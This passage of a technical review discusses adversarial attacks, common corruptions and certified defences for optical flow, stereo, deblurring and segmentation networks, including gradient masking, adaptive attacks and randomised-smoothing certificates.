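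Defending against whole-image attacks has so far required adversarial training. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned Robust FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT on 194 image pairs, recomputing the attacks during training. All three became more robust, even against a stronger attack not used in training. RAFT's error on clean images rose from 5.47 to 5.96 pixels after training against a perturbation budget of 0.002, and to 10.15 at 0.02, although the paper describes RAFT's loss of clean accuracy as small. Training at the smaller budget gave little protection against attacks at the larger one.

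### Does accuracy make a flow network easier to attack?

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared the accuracy of five optical flow networks with their robustness under PCFA. The outputs of the two most accurate networks, RAFT and GMA, changed the most. SPyNet was the least accurate, and its output changed the least. FlowNet2 and PWC-Net lay in between. The same pattern appeared on KITTI and Sintel, so they suggest that flow networks face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

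The choice of target exaggerates this trade-off. When the target is zero flow, a completely successful attack changes each predicted vector by exactly its original length, so a network that predicts short vectors can't change much. Under universal perturbations, which affect the output only slightly, SPyNet's vectors had an average length of 14.57 pixels and RAFT's 28.88. SPyNet evidently predicts much less motion even without an attack, which fits its poor accuracy in fast driving scenes.

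The models differ less in how close the attacked output comes to the target. With separate perturbations for each image pair, the average remaining distance was 3.22 pixels for FlowNet2, 3.59 for GMA, 3.76 for RAFT, 4.28 for PWC-Net and 4.54 for SPyNet. By this measure, FlowNet2 is the easiest to control.

Dividing these lengths by the length of each network's clean vectors gives a rough correction. The clean length is approximately the length that remains under a universal perturbation plus the change the perturbation causes, which gives about 17 pixels for SPyNet and about 25 for FlowNet2. By this measure, the attack leaves SPyNet with about 27% of its predicted motion, FlowNet2 with 13% and RAFT with 12%. SPyNet still looks somewhat more robust, but FlowNet2 has practically no advantage over RAFT. None of the five networks keeps a usable flow field, so the trade-off only affects how badly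 they fail.

### Stereo and depth from a single image

Stereo networks, like optical flow networks, match points between two images and are vulnerable to whole-image attacks. Schrodi and colleagues report that in 2021 Wong, Mundhra and Soatto severely disrupted stereo networks with imperceptible changes to each pixel. The perturbations transferred poorly to the next moment in a video, so an attacker would have to keep computing new ones. PSMNet, the stereo network that Lao and colleagues tried to protect by averaging shifted copies, is also vulnerable to whole-image attacks when undefended.

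Wong and colleagues made their stereo networks more robust by adding adversarially perturbed images to the training set, reportedly with little loss of accuracy. They generated those images once, before training, which takes less computation than full adversarial training, but the networks still weren't trained in the ordinary way.

*DispBench*, a stereo benchmark by Agnihotri and colleagues, runs FGSM, PGD, CosPGD and other attacks on published disparity networks with settings the user chooses. It also covers common corruptions. The field previously had no standard tool for these tests. A shared tool avoids the kind of implementation differences that made CosPGD scores for segmentation hard to compare, but evaluators still have to choose enough iterations.

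A network that estimates depth from a single photograph has no second image to match, so it has to infer distance from cues such as the size of familiar objects, their position on the ground and the texture of surfaces. Schrodi and colleagues therefore group these networks with classifiers and segmentation models, whose outputs depend directly on the features of one image.

Single-image depth networks have no correlation layer, so they have no equivalent of the wider matching window used to remedy striped patches. An attack can also change an object's apparent distance by altering the features that identify it, much as it would change a segmentation label, whereas in a stereo network a perturbation succeeds by creating a false match between two views. Results for flow and stereo therefore can't replace tests on single-image depth networks, and results for ordinary segmentation models are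 probably a better guide.

### Restoration networks can amplify a perturbation

A deblurring network has to strengthen fine detail that the blur has weakened. Suppose blur reduces a fine pattern to a tenth of its original contrast. A simple linear method restores the pattern by multiplying it by ten. If an attacker adds the same pattern to the blurred image with an amplitude of 2 colour steps, the error in the output is 20 steps. Neural networks are not linear and can learn what real images look like, but the example shows why good restoration and low sensitivity can conflict.

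Agnihotri and colleagues tested deblurring on the 1,111 test images of GoPro, a dataset of blurred photographs with sharp originals. They scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of colour values between 0 and 1. An MSE of 0.001 gives 30 decibels and an MSE of 0.01 gives 20. Both scores measure distance from the truth, so they combine the damage from the attack with the network's ordinary errors.

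The Baseline network is a simpler successor to Restormer, a transformer for image restoration. NAFNet simplifies the design further by removing the usual nonlinear activation functions, and it does better than Restormer on clean data. CosPGD damaged NAFNet's output significantly more than PGD or SegPGD did, and revealed after only three iterations that NAFNet was less robust than the Baseline network. Under PGD, the two looked about equally robust until the attack had run for 20 iterations. As in segmentation, a short run of a weaker attack could hide a difference between designs.

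CosPGD was no stronger than PGD on the Baseline network. Its weight may be as crude for restoration as it is for optical flow, because a black pixel and a white pixel produce the same softmax values and so count as perfectly aligned.

Transformers for image restoration are vulnerable as well as NAFNet, according to a separate study, *On the Unreasonable Vulnerability of Transformers for Image Restoration* (Agnihotri et al., 2023). Attention evidently doesn't protect restoration networks any more than it protected SegFormer.

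*Beware of Aliases* (2024), a later paper from the group, looks for an architectural remedy in how the network preserves the image signal. Aliasing, which turns fine patterns into false coarse ones when a network shrinks its features, is especially hard to handle in restoration. A segmentation network can discard fine texture and still label a road correctly, but a restoration network has to reproduce that texture, so it can't simply filter it out. The design has to preserve fine detail while preventing it from turning into false patterns.

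An alias-free network can stop an attacker from exploiting resizing errors. But preserving the signal also preserves any part of the attack that looks like real detail, because avoiding aliasing alone doesn't let the network distinguish a perturbation from real texture. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, list both restoration studies among the proposed remedies for adversarial vulnerability and caution that specialised attacks may overcome such remedies.

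### Noise, rain and disagreeing rankings

Flow networks cope much better with many ordinary disturbances than with attacks. Schrodi and colleagues applied common corruptions at several severities and found that most had little effect, but frost, snow and three kinds of noise could cause severe errors. They suspect that falling snow partly adds a second motion to the scene.

*RobustSpring* extends these tests to 20 corruptions, nine flow models, two scene flow models and six stereo models. (Scene flow combines motion in the image with changes in depth.) The benchmark builds on Spring, a dataset of rendered stereo videos, and makes many of the corruptions consistent over time and between the two cameras. For example, raindrops follow paths through the three-dimensional scene. Oei and colleagues measure robustness as the distance between predictions on clean and corrupted images, the same kind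 of measure that Schmalfuss and colleagues used for attacks.

Five of the flow networks also appear in the PCFA comparison. The table gives their end-point errors on clean images and how much their predictions change on average under corruption, both in pixels.

| Network | Clean error | Median of 20 corruptions | Mean of 20 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 1.47 | 7.01 | 1.33 | 63.71 |
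| SPyNet | 4.16 | 2.82 | 4.29 | 2.22 | 18.20 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 2.77 | 7.25 | 2.79 | 40.18 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 1.39 | 4.03 | 2.81 | 33.00 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 2.60 | 5.64 | 7.43 | 42.41 |

These rankings differ. GMA has the best median and mean, although it was among the networks that changed most under PCFA. SPyNet has the worst median but the second-best mean. FlowNet2 resists noise well but fails in rain, which accounts for nearly half of its mean.

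The noise results match the attack results most closely. Under each of the four kinds of noise in *RobustSpring*, FlowNet2 is the most stable, followed by SPyNet, PWC-Net, GMA and RAFT. RAFT and GMA were also the least robust under PCFA. Oei and colleagues suggest that accurate networks rely on fine detail, which both noise and attacks disturb.

With weather, the relationship reverses, and the more accurate of the nine flow models tended to have better average corruption scores, although the trend was weak. Rain and snow dominate that average. Accurate networks' errors stay near the particles, while other networks' errors spread across the background. Excluding the rain pixels changed the scores by at most 5%, so most of the difference doesn't come from networks correctly tracking the falling drops.

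How robust a network appears depends as much on the metric as on the corruption. GMFlow, a transformer-based network, has the second-smallest mean change of the nine, at 2.98 pixels, but on average 40.9% of its vectors move by more than one pixel, the highest share. FlowNet2 has the second-largest mean change but the second-lowest share, at 18.8%. GMFlow therefore makes many small errors, while FlowNet2 makes fewer but much larger ones. By these measures, FlowNet2 would better suit a system that needs precise motion everywhere, and GMFlow one that has to avoid extreme errors.

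The stereo results are just as uneven. Under Gaussian noise, RAFT-Stereo's disparities changed by an average of 20.44 pixels, compared with 80.89 for one version of LEAStereo. In rain the order reversed, with changes of 79.42 pixels for RAFT-Stereo and 22.14 for LEAStereo. Training data also affects stability. A second version of LEAStereo, trained on KITTI, had a similar median change but varied much less across corruptions, with a standard deviation of 5.15 pixels instead of 31.33. For scene flow, M-FUSE's motion estimates were more stable than RAFT-3D's, but its disparities were less stable.

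Oei and colleagues tested whether their noise results carry over to real images, using the noisiest tenth of KITTI. Flow models that were relatively stable under artificial noise generally did well there too. The one exception was FlowFormer, which may have benefited from training on KITTI. For stereo, *DispBench* found that artificial corruptions on synthetic scenes did not represent real ones, and it recommends applying them to real photographs. These findings can both be true, because Oei and colleagues' result covers only noise and only optical flow.

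Corruptions can also affect just one of the two frames, which disrupts matching directly. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) includes such pairs in its benchmark. According to the paper, FlowBench, another recent benchmark, covers adversarial attacks, common corruptions and a mix of source datasets, but not unequally corrupted frame pairs. Testing the same models under both attacks and corruptions is the most direct way to find out whether the two rankings agree.

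SEA-RAFT, the newest of the nine flow models in *RobustSpring*, has the lowest clean error, at 0.36 pixels. Its predictions change by only 1.49 pixels under Gaussian noise, and only FlowNet2's change less, so an accurate model need not be sensitive to noise. It would be useful to test whether SEA-RAFT is also stable under perturbations that an attacker has optimised against it, because PCFA's comparison predates the model.

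## Does surviving one attack mean that a model is robust?

A model that survives one attack can still fail completely under another with the same budget, as DDC-AT did in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. The statement that a model is robust can mean at least four things, which need different evidence:

- The model survives one attack with particular settings, such as 20 iterations of PGD at 8/255. A single experiment can establish this attack-specific robustness.
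- The model survives every known attack within the budget. This takes many experiments, and the result can expire. DDC-AT looked robust when its developers published it in 2021, and SegPGD broke it a year later.
- No perturbation within the budget works, including those that nobody has found yet. This is general robustness, and only a mathematical proof can establish it.
- The model also withstands disturbances outside that budget, such as fog, camera noise or perturbations measured in another norm. Each kind of disturbance needs its own evidence.

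### Failure is conclusive, survival is not

Let $h$ be a performance score such as pixel accuracy. If an attack finds a perturbation $\delta_A$ within the budget, then

$$h\big(f(x+\delta_A),y\big)\ \ge\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}h\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\ \ge\ c(x).$$

The left side is the score under the attack, and the middle term is the score under the worst perturbation in the budget. The right side, $c(x)$, is a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the score under any perturbation in the budget. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) calls the middle term the worst-case performance and notes that computing it exactly is infeasible in practice. Evaluators can only narrow the range it lies in, by using stronger attacks to lower the upper bound and better proofs to raise the lower bound.

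If an attack leaves 40% of the pixels correct, a different attack may leave fewer, so the worst case lies anywhere between 0% and 40%. For instance, the best mixture of two experts held up better under PGD than under a universal perturbation of the same size. Only an attack that leaves 0% establishes the worst case, because accuracy cannot fall further. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way past a defence but a defender must show that there is none.

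### How a model can hide its gradient

Gradient masking is the most common reason why a strong-looking attack fails on a vulnerable model. A simple change to any segmentation network shows how masking works. Suppose a pixel has two possible classes, with a logit of 3 for the correct class and 1 for the other. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.88, so the cross-entropy gradient with respect to its logit has a magnitude of 0.12.

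Suppose we now multiply all the network's logits by 100. The pixel's logits become 300 and 100, and the first is still larger, so the predicted class doesn't change. The same is true at every pixel of every image, attacked or not, so the new model is exactly as vulnerable as the old one. But the probability of the wrong class is now $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

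PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would not stop it, but a gradient of exactly zero has no sign and stalls the attack. On a real image the stall would be partial. Confident, correct pixels would contribute no gradient, but pixels that are already wrong or have nearly tied logits, for example at the edges of objects, still would.

A loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits works equally well on both models. The masked spherical loss from the first version of SEA divides the correct logit by the length of the whole logit vector. The result is 0.95 for both the original pixel (3/√10) and the scaled one (300/√100,000), and the gradient with respect to the image is also the same. An attacker who noticed the factor of 100 could also keep the cross-entropy loss and divide the logits by 100 first.

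The current version of SEA has no such loss. Its three losses all depend on the softmax probability of the correct class, and their gradients vanish when that probability rounds to 1. Judging by the losses' formulas, multiplying the logits by 100 could raise an ordinary network's SEA score without making the network more robust.

SEA also lacks an attack that needs no gradients. AutoAttack includes one for classifiers, partly to catch defences that mask gradients, but designing an efficient one for segmentation is a separate research problem. According to Croce and colleagues, masking is seldom a problem in adversarially trained models, which were their main subject. Their claim does not cover models that get their apparent robustness from a gate, a median, random changes to the input or a filter. A SEA score near zero still shows that such a model is not robust, but a high score could be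 the result of masked gradients.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for classifiers from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose developers all claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the developers had set. The other two defences used adversarial training.

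Their attacks address three causes. One is that some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a filter rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 4, so that 101 becomes 100. A very small change to 101 still gives 100, so the derivative is zero. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the prediction, but computes the gradient as if the rounding left its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many iterations still leads to a harmful perturbation. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

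Other defences transform the image at random, so the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. The attacker then averages the gradient over many random transformations $t$:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big].$$

A third group of defenses runs the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the loop by searching among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

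Input denoising is the defence for segmentation that most needs this kind of test. In 2020 Cho and colleagues proposed an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a clean image from a disturbed one. In 2021 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a Wiener filter, which weakens patterns in the image where noise is strong compared with the real content. An ordinary segmentation network then processes the cleaned image. Both defences have been tested only against attacks of limited budget. Stronger tests have broken similar defences for classifiers. Croce and colleagues cite work on this by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues, who published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* in 2020.

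Both filters are differentiable or nearly so, which lets an attacker treat the filter and the network as one deeper network. As with alias-free downsampling, the attacker would then favour patterns that the filter lets through. Suppose a filter weakens a fine pattern to a fifth of its strength. A perturbation of 8 colour steps would still come out as 1.6 steps, more than three times the half step that leaves an ordinary PSPNet with almost no accuracy. To reduce 8 steps to half a step, the filter would have to weaken every harmful pattern sixteenfold, including those that resemble real detail. This rough estimate suggests that a denoiser's success against a weak attack will not carry over to a strong one.

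### What to check in an evaluation

Evaluators should first increase the number of iterations until the score stops falling, because the attack may have stopped too early. With SEA, scores fell substantially between 50 and 300 iterations and hardly at all after that. A flat curve shows that this attack has converged, but a different attack might lower the score further.

Restarting the attack from several random points tests whether the search gets stuck. If the runs end at very different scores, the attack is unreliable. Similar scores are weaker evidence that it is reliable. In the example with the scaled logits, the gradient would be zero at most starting points, so the runs would end at similar scores that make the model look more robust than it is.

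A loss can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so evaluators should try several, including at least one computed on the logits without the softmax.

Raising the budget until performance reaches zero tests the attack more than the model. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the image with a different one, so any model that responds to its input has to fail. If the score levels off above zero, the attack is not working properly. For example, when Croce and colleagues raised the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 against DDC-AT on PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy fell only from 7.1% to 4.5% under their version of CosPGD, but from 1.2% to 0.0% under the Jensen-Shannon loss. Reaching zero at a large budget shows that the gradients are useful there, but the attack may still miss the worst perturbation at a smaller budget.

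Transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks are important because they do not use the target's gradients. A white-box attacker could use the same perturbations, so if either kind of attack does more damage, the white-box attack has failed. An attack has also failed if it does less damage with many steps than with one, or if random sampling finds harmful perturbations that PGD misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points.

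Gradient-free attacks need a lot of computation in segmentation. The most direct way to estimate a gradient without computing it is to change one colour value at a time and run the model again after each change. A single step on a crop of 473 by 473 pixels would take 671,187 runs. Estimates from random directions need fewer runs but are noisier.

If a defence adds anything to the network, such as a filter, a vote or a gate, the attacker should compute gradients through the whole defended network. Otherwise, the result only covers an attacker who does not know about the defence. The stereo and optical flow results for averaging shifted copies have this limitation.

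A defence that passes all these checks may still obfuscate gradients. After Athalye and colleagues published their list of warning signs, other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as enough to rule out obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

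### Perturbations from several other networks

A transfer test is only as strong as the networks that supply the perturbations, which researchers call surrogates. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, compared one surrogate with groups of two to six. Their attack runs PGD on a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i L_i\big(f_i(x),y\big),$$

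because a perturbation that misleads several networks is more likely to mislead an unknown one. The attacker can also make a few queries. After running the perturbed image through the target, the attacker raises or lowers one weight $\alpha_i$, computes a new perturbation, and keeps the change if it does more damage. This requires access to the target's output but not to its weights or gradients.

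The targets were ordinary PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models, and each design was tested with a 50-layer and a 101-layer ResNet backbone. The six surrogates had other designs, but all used the 50-layer backbone. The table gives the targets' mIoU on Cityscapes at 8/255, in percent.

| Source of the perturbation | Queries | PSPNet, 50 layers | PSPNet, 101 layers | DeepLabV3, 50 layers | DeepLabV3, 101 layers |
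|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| PSPNet with 50 layers | none | 3.43 | 24.18 | 5.05 | 25.74 |
| Two surrogates | none | 5.07 | 8.32 | 5.19 | 8.74 |
| Six surrogates | none | 3.62 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| Two surrogates | 20 | 1.38 | 2.88 | 1.15 | 3.50 |
| Six surrogates | 20 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

When the attack uses PSPNet as its only surrogate, the networks with 101 layers keep about a third of their clean mIoU. An attack that uses six surrogates removes most of what is left, even though none of the six has the 101-layer backbone. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the deeper backbone adds robustness. Defences tested against perturbations from only one other network, as the continually learning student of Bär and colleagues was, have likewise passed only an easy version of this test.

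In the first column, the PSPNet with 50 layers is both source and target, so 3.43% is the result of a white-box attack with plain PGD. The attack with six surrogates and 20 queries leaves 0.90% without using that network's gradients. This is one of the warning signs, but gradient masking is probably not the cause, because a stronger white-box attack by Gu and colleagues reached 0.82% on the same network. The sign shows only that the white-box attack was too weak, and further tests are needed to find out why.

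Steering the output towards a chosen label is harder. Cai and colleagues tried to relabel the largest region of each image, often the road, as the class that the model considered least likely there. On the 101-layer DeepLabV3, the attack relabelled 7.6% of the region's pixels with one surrogate and 16.1% with five. With five surrogates and twenty queries, it relabelled 69.7%.

The choice of surrogates also matters for systems that compare the outputs of different kinds of models. Perturbations computed on object detectors had little effect on a segmentation model, and vice versa. When the surrogates included both kinds, a single perturbation of at most 10/255 succeeded against both targets, at rates between 60% and 70%. A car that checks its segmentation against a detector could therefore get wrong outputs from both models.

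### Certificates from random noise

A certificate does not depend on how well an attack works, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced for large image classifiers in 2019, derives one from a network's behaviour under random noise. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it to segmentation in a procedure called SegCertify. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and counts the labels at each pixel. If one label's share is above a threshold $\tau$ with enough statistical confidence, the pixel gets that label. Otherwise, the model abstains and leaves the pixel unlabelled. The certified ℓ2 radius is

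$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or 0.17.

The formula works because a perturbation $\delta$ only shifts the cloud of noisy images. If the shift is short compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and no label's share can change much. A label with a share of $p$ keeps a share of at least

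$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the share is 75%, this lower limit falls to 50% at the certified radius, so the label keeps its majority within that radius. This argument holds for any network.

The proof guarantees only that the majority label at a certified pixel stays the same, although Fischer and colleagues and a later paper, *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), both state that the output there will not change. If the model abstains below a threshold of 75%, an attack within the radius could make it abstain by lowering a label's share from 80% to 60%. An attacker may therefore be able to remove a label even where the certificate rules out replacing it with another.

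The large number of pixels makes the statistics difficult. A Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, so if each pixel's test had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, one image could contain about 2,000 false certificates. Fischer and colleagues limit the chance of any false certificate in the image to at most 0.1%. The simplest correction divides 0.1% by the number of pixels, which requires an error rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. (They use the slightly less strict Holm correction.) If a label's true share were only 75%, the chance that 100 noisy copies would all agree on it would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is low enough. For a threshold of 95%, the same chance is 0.6%, and it takes about 420 unanimous copies to meet the requirement, which is why larger radii need more computation.

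The table shows results for 100 Cityscapes images. Fischer and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image for all smoothed models except the one in the last row, for which they used 500. "Half" and "quarter" mean that the network processed an image shrunk to that fraction of its original width and height.

| Model | $\sigma$ | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
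|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, full size | – | – | 97% | 81% | – | 0.5 |
| Noise training, full size | – | – | 91% | 57% | – | 0.5 |
| Smoothed, full size | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| Smoothed, full size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| Smoothed, half size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| Smoothed, quarter size | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

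The certificates do not depend on adversarial training, because Fischer and colleagues trained these networks on images with Gaussian noise. The noise training itself lowers accuracy by 6 points and mIoU by 24. Shrinking the image first removes some of the noise, which explains why the half-size model still works at $\sigma=0.5$ and the full-size one does not. The results are weaker on Pascal Context, a dataset with 59 object classes, where accuracy falls from the ordinary network's 77% to 55% at a radius of 0.17, with abstentions at 22% of the pixels.

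A radius of 0.17 is also very small for images of this size. If colour values range from 0 to 1, it allows an attacker to change a single value by 43 steps on the 8-bit scale, or all 6.3 million values in the image by only 0.017 steps each. The certificate therefore covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 0.017/255, while the smallest budget in the PSPNet tests was 0.25/255. Even the radius of 0.82 covers only about 0.08/255. These models may resist larger perturbations, but the certificate does not prove that they do.

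Smoothing can also work with existing weights. Fischer and colleagues report that in 2020 Salman and colleagues certified ready-made classifiers by placing a denoiser in front of them. Unlike the filters of Cho and Kapoor, this denoiser serves to help the network recognise images under random noise, and the vote over many noisy copies provides the guarantee.

### Certificates from a limit on sensitivity

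In December 2025, Massena and colleagues published a faster approach that builds the guarantee into the network. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if a change in its input can change its output by at most $L$ times as much:

$$\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2 .$$

Massena and colleagues constrain every layer so that the whole network satisfies this inequality with a known $L$. Suppose $L$ is 1 and a pixel's highest logit is 0.3 above the next. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the highest logit by 0.15 and raises the next by 0.15, which has an ℓ2 length of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Because $L$ is 1, no input perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 length can change that pixel's label. In general, a pixel with a gap of $m$ has a certified radius of $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$.

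An attacker who wants to change many pixels has to divide the budget between them. If $R_\omega$ is the radius of pixel $\omega$, the pixels in a set $S$ can only all change if

$$\sum_{\omega\in S}R_\omega^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

To find the largest possible set, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the sum reaches $\varepsilon^2$. If every pixel had a radius of 0.001, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could change at most 10,000 pixels, or about 1% of a 1024 by 1024 image. The true number may be much lower, because the calculation allows every small enough change in the output, even if no real perturbation produces it.

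The table compares a Lipschitz-constrained DeepLabV3 with SegCertify applied to an unconstrained version of the network. The data are 1024 by 1024 pixel Cityscapes images, and abstentions count as errors.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Runs of the network | Certified pixel accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 60 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 |
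| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 |

With 60 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote can't establish a share much above 70%. A radius of 0.17 then requires stronger noise, which damages the segmentation. With 80 to 120 copies, SegCertify overtakes the Lipschitz network but takes about 600 times as long. Massena and colleagues don't mention using adversarial examples to train their own network. They trained the SegCertify network with a 2019 method that can combine noise with adversarial training, but it is unclear whether they used both.

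The constraint reduces clean accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained for accuracy alone, the constrained network reached 92.1% pixel accuracy and 51.8% mIoU, compared with 94.4% and 64.6% for the same design without constraints. This constrained network was too sensitive to give useful certificates, so they trained the certified network with a different setting that gives up some accuracy for larger logit gaps. In a test on smaller images, the constraint increased training time modestly, by 9% with large batches. The method does not yet cover standard transformers, because ordinary attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

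Certified pixel accuracy, like accuracy under attack, hides poor results on small classes. On Cityscapes, the IoU for people is 47.4% without an attack. The certificate guarantees at least 31.8% at a budget of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and only 3.8% at 0.1, where the certified pixel accuracy is still 81.8%. In endoscopy images, the certificate at 0.1 guarantees that an attack can make the network miss no more than about 61% of the pixels that show a polyp. Both guarantees cover every possible attack within the budget, but they are too weak to reassure pedestrians or patients.

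Massena and colleagues also attacked a Lipschitz network on 500 photographs of pets, using three segmentation attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image. At small budgets, the accuracy under attack was close to the certified accuracy, so there is little doubt about the worst-case accuracy. The gap widened at larger budgets, where the attacks may be missing harmful perturbations, the certificate may underestimate robustness, or both.

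### Other norms, fog and noise

Even a perfect certificate covers only the perturbations in its stated set. Brightening a Cityscapes image by 10 colour steps everywhere changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 98, nearly 600 times the certified radius of 0.17. Most models handle this change easily, but the certificate does not apply to it. A model that handles fog and brightness changes well may also fail under a perturbation too small to see, as InternImage did in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*.

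Robustness does not automatically carry over between norms either. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited protection against attacks measured in another norm. Randomised smoothing can certify robustness to other sets of perturbations if the noise is changed to match. Fischer and colleagues list Laplace noise for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. They also certified robustness to rotations for a network that labels the parts of three-dimensional objects, with an accuracy of 69%. None of these guarantees covers rain on a camera lens, and each needs its own calculation.
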